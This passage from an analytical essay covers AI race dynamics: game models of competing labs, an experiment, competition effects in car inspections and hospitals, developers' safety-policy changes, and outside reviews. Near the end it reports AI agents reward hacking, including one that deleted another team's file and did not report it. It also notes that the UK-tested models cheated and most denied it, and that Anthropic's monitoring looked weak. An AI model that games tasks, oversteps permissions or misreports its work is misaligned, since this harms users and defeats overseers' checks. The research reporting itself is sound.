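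Labs hurry partly because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. If all three labs arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. A lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals has a 55 percent chance.

Labs also hurry because they don't count the risk they impose on their rivals. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three labs, so if one lab speeds up and makes a catastrophe more likely, a third of the added expected loss falls on that lab and two thirds on its rivals.

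Suppose each of three labs puts half its computing power into research, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three took a month longer, the chance would fall to about 73 percent. Gan measures this benefit as an 8.3 percent reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period. A lab that delayed alone would get only a third of that benefit, or about 2.75 percent. It would lose 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its rivals would be more likely to win the prize. These losses equal the benefit, so the lab has no reason to slow down. If a rule delayed all three labs together, none would fall behind the others, so each would lose only 0.25 percent and get the full 8.3 percent benefit.

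More generally, labs speed up until

**V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,**

where *V* is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove, *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, and sets it to maximise their joint value, the labs would stop speeding up at *V* = *r*, or 0.25 percent.

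| Scenario | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

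The common rule would almost stop capability research at first. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so labs under the rule would need almost five years to match the computing power that racing labs put into research at the start. A government that thinks its rival is about a year behind may find the last row more realistic. A year of extra time would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, 28 percentage points lower than in the race.

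A government could instead require more safety research and let labs choose their speed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because speed is less dangerous when more is known about safety. With a common rule on research as well, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

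Real labs may speed up less than the model predicts. Serving customers doesn't add to a lab's payoff in the model, so with a 25 percent safety share the labs stop doing it entirely. Real labs need revenue from customers to pay for their computing.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, in which companies promised controls and audits, and concludes that the Accord won't slow the race. It doesn't limit how much research a lab does, so each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could lower the risk by leading labs to do more or better safety research, but labs would respond by going faster, as they do under the safety requirement. The model doesn't cover an auditor who finds a dangerous fault and persuades a company to hold back an AI system, which would slow at least that company.

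A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, since every lab could gain by breaking it. If one lab kept its promise anyway and cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. People who make the race argument usually expect rivals to do the opposite. But if the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

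All of these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts, so they are not evidence that the real risk is 75 percent. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule still helps a lot, lowering the risk to 3.8 percent, but that is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

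It is also uncertain how much of the danger comes from the prize for arriving early. In the main scenario, removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if labs already counted all of the risk they add, removing the prize would close only another 39 percent of the original gap. No single figure describes the prize's effect, because the prize and labs' failure to count all of that risk multiply each other's effects.

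The model's most important omission for the race argument is foreign labs. Its common rule binds every competitor. If the rule bound only American labs, they could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, unless China also agreed to slow down.

### When racing stops

In the models above, each developer makes one choice and sticks to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible only when the most capable model exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

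The firms can race at top speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Their choice depends on how dangerous racing is.

| Hazard from racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | The firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

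In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Pacing is worth about 16 percent more to each firm than racing, but a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what does best by racing too. In this middle range, each firm mainly needs a reason to believe that the other will hold back. Above the upper limit, firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves without a government.

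Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If *g* is 0.5, the hazard is below both limits and the firms race. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that keeps level with safety then gives up only a tenth of its speed. Gan finds instead that better safety research leads labs to go faster. The difference is that Fudenberg and Koh let firms develop at a completely safe speed, whereas in Gan's model even slow development carries some risk.

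The hopeful result also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety at the start. If the gap is already large, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Restraint is harder when firms can develop models in secret before releasing them, because one firm can build a lead that its rival discovers too late to prevent. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then last only if the delay between development and release is short. Outside evaluators who work within companies and report on unreleased models could shorten the period of secrecy.

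This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capability generally makes a race more dangerous. In their model the teams move only once, so a team that learns it is in a close race can only respond by cutting safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, a firm can also use the information to stop as soon as its rival stops, or to punish a rival that speeds up. Real developers release models every few months and follow each other closely, so a model with repeated moves seems more realistic.

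Trust matters as well as information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, they stop by the point where the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the extra risk. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster. In one version of the model, they always do if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

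Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more pessimistic about high risk. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are enough firms in the market, they race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

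The two game models differ in how much a firm can protect itself by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most capable AI model. A leader that stays level with safety knowledge is therefore safe until its rival catches up, even if the rival never stops racing. At high risk, that safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up. In the game model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that holds back can still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm. High risk alone may therefore not end a race, but it is more likely to if the leader can make itself safer by slowing down, whatever its rivals do.

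### Where a government customer comes in

None of these models includes a government that buys AI, so any conclusion about state purchasing is an inference from them. In Gan's formula, the effect of a purchase depends on whether it makes arriving first more valuable. A large exclusive contract for the first or most capable model adds to the prize for arriving first. If a contract is instead open to every lab that meets a safety standard, regardless of when the lab arrives, a lab can earn the added value without beating its rivals.

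Suppose the prize is worth 3 units and each of the three labs has other business worth 1 unit, which matches Gan's main scenario. If the government adds a contract worth 1 unit and the winner of the race gets it, the prize's share of the industry's value rises from one half to four sevenths. Labs then speed up until another month of delay would remove 9.3 percent of the hazard, instead of 8.25 percent. Judging by Gan's other results, they would put more than 75 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be above 79 percent.

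If the government instead divides the same money equally among labs that meet its safety standard, and all three meet it, the prize's share falls to three sevenths. The limit falls to 7.2 percent, research to about 30 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe to about 68 percent. These reductions come only from making victory a smaller part of what a lab can earn, and don't include any benefit from the standard.

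Actual government purchases are much smaller than this. Anthropic's figures implied that governments would supply less than 2 percent of its revenue in 2026. If a winner-take-all contract added 2 percent to the industry's value, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would rise by only about one percentage point. A government's effect on the prize could be larger if its choice of supplier also influenced private customers or brought political protection.

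A safety condition works only if officials can check it. If a lab can pass the government's test without making its model safer, the money gives it no reason to improve safety. A contract for the first lab to pass still rewards speed, but only among labs that meet the standard.

Governments could also fund AI development instead of buying finished products. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but can also make it safer if there are few enough firms, because firms then spend some of the resources on safety. With too many firms, extra resources make a disaster more likely. The researchers also see promise in a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, which the Harris School of Public Policy says could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

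### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game based on earlier theoretical models of an AI race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

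| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

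These rules heavily reward a small amount of risk-taking. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the race with 110.4 units and face a setback risk of only 10 percent, even in the 90 percent group, so their average payoff would be about 99 units.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. The researchers measured willingness to take risks by asking people to choose among gambles, and those choices didn't predict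 what people did in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. But 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

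The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned ones failed. They estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe depended on the previous round. In the table, a positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely, and a small *p* means that chance alone would rarely produce a result that strong. The coefficients apply when the player had just chosen Safe, and the one for race position applies only when the rival had also chosen Safe.

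| | Not adjusting for the player's first choice | Adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Each step by which the player was ahead | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |

A coefficient of 0.640 means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. This fits the idea that unsafe development spreads as competitors copy each other. However, in the kind of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the coefficient was only 0.282 and just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

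The evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is much weaker, even though that claim gives the paper its title. A coefficient of −0.296 means that a player who would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. The result is barely significant with an adjustment for the player's first choice, and not significant without it. In simpler versions of the analysis, which assume that race position has the same effect whatever the players did last, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Even in the version that supports the title, the effect reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe when their rival had chosen Safe.

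Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the game with four simple strategies, such as always choosing Safe or copying the rival's last move. It roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe in each group, but this is weak support for the theory because the researchers picked the strategies after seeing the data. The model also fits best when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

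In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so it didn't test the shared danger central to Gan's model. Everyone also had a competitor, so the results can't show that competition made people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed and the same risk of a setback.

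## How competing firms have treated safety checks

Economists have come closer than the AI race experiment to testing whether competition makes people less careful, by comparing firms that have many competitors with firms in the same industry that have few. They found that competition led garages to pass cars that should have failed an emissions test, but led hospitals to keep more patients alive. The effect seems to depend on what customers can see and who suffers when quality is poor.

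### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests that cars need to stay on the road. The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can still compete by being lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, which could cost the garage profitable repair work.

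Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. The figure was 0.09 points after adjusting for neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so one more rival means that about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes.

Areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a police department's cars, and have no customers to lose. Nearby rivals didn't raise these garages' pass rates. They also used a change in the testing rules. Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, and the rules made this easier for cars built before the 2001 model year. Each rival added about 0.25 points to the pass rate for those cars and almost nothing for newer ones.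 That pattern is hard to explain without cheating. New garages, which were struggling to win customers, responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare pass rates before and after a new company arrived. The new competition made existing companies nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass a car. On the smog test alone, the pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so companies rejected only about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new company opened, apparently because existing companies wanted a reputation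 for being easy. Air monitors in these markets recorded about 20 percent more pollution.

The effect was strongest where a company had been the only one in its market, and rivals after the first added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect. The New York figure may therefore be small because most garages there already had competition, even if the nearest rival was more than two blocks away.

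If AI follows the same pattern, care falls most when a second developer appears, and one more rival after that, Chinese or American, makes little difference. This is only an analogy, but it counts against treating each new Chinese model as another reason to loosen safeguards.

### Hospitals that save more patients

In 2006 the English government made public hospitals compete for patients. Family doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals, and a new booking system showed distances and waiting times. The government also fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by being better or more convenient.

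Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals that had many competitors nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. They measured how concentrated each hospital's market was with the Herfindahl index,

**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,**

where each *s* is one hospital's share of the patients. Two hospitals of equal size give an index of 0.5 and four give 0.25, so a lower number means more competition. Hospitals in more concentrated markets serve as the comparison group, because the reform gave their patients few new choices.

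After the reform, a market with a concentration index 10 percent lower had 2.46 percent fewer deaths among heart-attack patients in hospital. The average death rate was 13.2 percent, so the fall was about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one death a year at an average hospital. Hospitals that faced more competition didn't spend more to achieve this. The researchers published the final version of their study in 2013. Its main result, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), was that survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

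People having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. The researchers used heart attack deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, on the theory that a hospital competing for planned operations will improve its other care too. They found that hospitals with lower death rates before the reform later attracted more of the patients who could choose.

An earlier experiment with competition in the same health service had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but heart-attack death rates were higher. Hospitals evidently reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, at the expense of the quality of care, which was harder for them to judge. The evidence remains disputed. Bevan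 and Skellern reviewed it for a medical journal and questioned whether it justified extending competition further.

| Setting | What customers can see | Who suffers from poor quality | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York and Chile | Whether their car passes | Mostly other people, who breathe the air | More dirty cars pass |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Some information about quality | The patient | Fewer deaths |
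| English hospitals in the 1990s | Waiting times, but little about death rates | The patient | More deaths and shorter waits |

AI products combine features of all these cases. A company that buys a coding assistant will often notice if it breaks things and can switch to a competitor, so competition should make assistants more reliable. But competition is more likely to weaken a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon, because the customer gains nothing from it and may find it annoying when it blocks a harmless request. The analogy has limits, because a garage never goes out of business over the smoke from one car, while an AI developer might not survive a disaster that people traced to its model.

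### Testing times at OpenAI

No economist has measured the effect of competition on AI developers as carefully as its effect on garages. There are only a few developers, and they face many of the same rivals, which makes the effect hard to isolate. The available evidence is a record of what they did and the reasons they gave. Rivalry may lead a company to drop a safety check, but a company without rivals could also drop one to earn revenue sooner, and any company may do so after deciding that the risk is smaller than it thought.

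In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people who knew OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would have missed them.

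OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for tests with a fixed list of questions, which a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for open-ended testing, in which people look for problems nobody has anticipated. OpenAI was also releasing models far more often by 2025, so six months of testing would have lasted longer than many models stayed current.

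The newspaper's anonymous sources said the tests were shortened because of competition, mainly from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all of which are American. A Chinese company may also have affected release dates. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", though he didn't say it would test them less. Neither Altman nor the newspaper's sources named government customers as a reason.

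### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

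The reasoning behind the clause holds only if the rival's model is about as good. If anyone can download an unprotected model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same explanation in ChatGPT stops few determined people. But Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking when Moonshot announced it, so its release would have been a poor reason to drop those models' safeguards against hacking. The clause could also start a chain reaction, in which each company loosens its safeguards a little because another has just done so. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

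Anthropic weakened its safety promises in stages. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It would loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not.

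Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Its other reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the strictest safeguards were more than one company could manage alone. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

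Anthropic therefore openly gave rivalry as a reason for the change, along with new beliefs about how well tests work. Ordinary commercial pressure may also have mattered, since a pause would have cost the company a great deal of revenue and it had an interest in concluding that pausing was unwise. The new policy fits the game-theory models in which developers would slow down together but not alone.

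Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day that Anthropic changed the policy, so the Pentagon may have played a part. CNN quoted a source who said the two were unrelated. That is plausible, because the pause commitment concerned catastrophic risks from future models, while the Pentagon wanted permission for particular uses of existing ones. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms two days later, which would have been odd if it had changed the policy to please Hegseth.

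Google gave a reason much closer to the race argument in February 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They also wanted companies and governments to work together on national security. They didn't name China, and dropping the pledge removed a limit on uses without shortening any safety test. Still, this is the clearest case here of a developer citing competition between nations as a reason to remove a safeguard.

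### Outside reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with regular reports on the risks of its models. It had tried this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used that report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to stop people from using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing alarming things it could have kept to itself, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to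 sensitive resources.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

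This matters for the race argument because safety that comes from limited capability disappears as models improve. If METR is right, a developer that speeds up has less time to build safeguards that work on a stronger model. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

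METR has also examined whether Anthropic's models could automate research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to internal data when it reviewed the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

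Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the company's policy. A developer might change a threshold because it has learned what the old one failed to measure, or because a model is about to cross it and rivals aren't waiting. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only if they see the internal evidence, which is a good reason to give them access.

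On 15 October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so.

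SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes and that the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to its findings, since METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in all three of these reviews.

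The reviews don't show that rivalry caused the weaknesses they describe, because nobody knows how good Anthropic's monitoring would be if it had no competitors. But Anthropic did add an outside check during an intense race. Amodei made the commitment unilaterally in September and called on every frontier developer to match it. Hosting six evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, though, so it is a much easier promise for one company to keep alone.

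### Complaints from departing staff

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised that research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

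Leike's complaint was about products, which suggests ordinary commercial pressure more than fear of a particular rival. Even a company with no competitors would earn money at once from computing power that runs a popular chatbot, but not from computing power used for research on future risks.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but didn't say where it came from. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and noted that he hadn't been in charge of its safeguards as a whole, but its reply didn't address the pressure he described.

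Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but those who leave in protest aren't typical of the staff, and people who are content rarely say so publicly. Silence is also poor evidence that people are content. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departure agreements let it threaten to take the shares of former employees who criticised it. The company then dropped those terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

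### Models that companies held back

Developers have also delayed releases for safety. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly to do more testing and partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained a huge public following. Anthropic released Claude the next March. The delay didn't prevent the race, and the company probably lost customers because of it, which may help to explain why it later stopped believing that acting alone would work.

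In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model because, chief executive Sam Altman said, it needed more time for safety tests. Unlike a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers, an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released the model about three weeks later. Altman had acknowledged earlier that year, when DeepSeek's open models were attracting wide attention, that OpenAI needed a different approach to such models. Chinese competition may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to build the model, but it didn't stop the company from delaying it.

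Anthropic waited longer with Mythos in 2026. About two months passed between the announcement and the release of Fable 5, the public version, and selected organisations used the time to look for flaws in their software. Holding the model back also had commercial advantages, because a limited release brings publicity and saves scarce computing power.

These delays lasted from a few weeks to several months. They show that a developer can wait for a while and remain competitive, as Anthropic did. They provide little evidence about whether a developer would wait a year, or at all if a rival were about to release something better. Companies also have no reason to disclose which models they released too early.

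### Cheating rates among models that face the same rivals

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to get a good score without properly doing its task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

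The test puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats every variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. These are some of the results for the 20 models it tested:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
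| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All these developers compete for many of the same customers, but the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and two of Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight. Competition therefore doesn't force every developer to the same low standard, and a company's priorities must matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also lead the capability race, made the seven models with the lowest rates. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

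The results don't show that competition is harmless. All of the models might cheat less if their developers had more time, and there is no developer without rivals to compare them with. The developers also differ in funding, staff and the kind of model they were building. Google's Flash models, for instance, are the cheaper and faster ones in its range.

Competition should also help to correct reward hacking. A customer who pays an agent to fix software soon notices if it has only made the error message disappear, which makes this fault closer to the hospital in the earlier table than to the emissions test. Gray Swan also tests protections that mainly benefit strangers, such as those against helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt to get around these protections succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. Comparing those scores over several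 years, as competition grew or eased, would test the claims of the race argument's critics better than any single ranking.

Low rates in one test don't guarantee honest behaviour in another. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The British and Gray Swan tests used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much models have improved since the summer.

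### What experts report and what they believe

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, while rivalry among them was intensifying. Several also added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most of these measures were voluntary. The count of frameworks shows only how many companies issued documents, and it would include OpenAI's revised framework despite the clause about rivals.

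Bengio and colleagues also conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models can more often distinguish tests from real use. This is another explanation for weak assurance besides haste, since a developer that spent as long on testing as it did in 2023 would now learn less from it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

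The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. Their average estimate of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 was 16.6 percent, assuming companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold.

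Saeri and colleagues state that these numbers summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a long study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. The survey also can't settle whether competition makes developers less careful, because the definition the experts rated already assumes that it does. And since the definition covers both companies and states, a high rating could reflect fear of a contest between OpenAI and Google or one between the United States and China.

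The experts also rated the 24 risks for a future in which companies and governments adopt practical safeguards. In that case they gave only five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and competitive dynamics wasn't one of them. All the estimates stayed above 5 percent, so the average for competitive dynamics must have dropped from 16.6 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. The experts evidently believe safeguards can remove much of the danger even while competition continues.

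## Buying as a way to demand stronger safeguards

A government that wants safer AI can make strict safeguards a condition of purchase, which suppliers must meet to get public money. State demand can therefore strengthen safeguards, though the race argument treats it as a reason to loosen them. *A National Framework for AI Procurement* (Zhang, Gordon and Jonsson, 2021) proposes common federal purchasing rules to make public AI safer and fairer. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* makes a similar case for armed forces. Purchasing requirements can influence how engineers design a weapon, whereas a legal review determines whether armed forces may use it.

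### How a safety condition works

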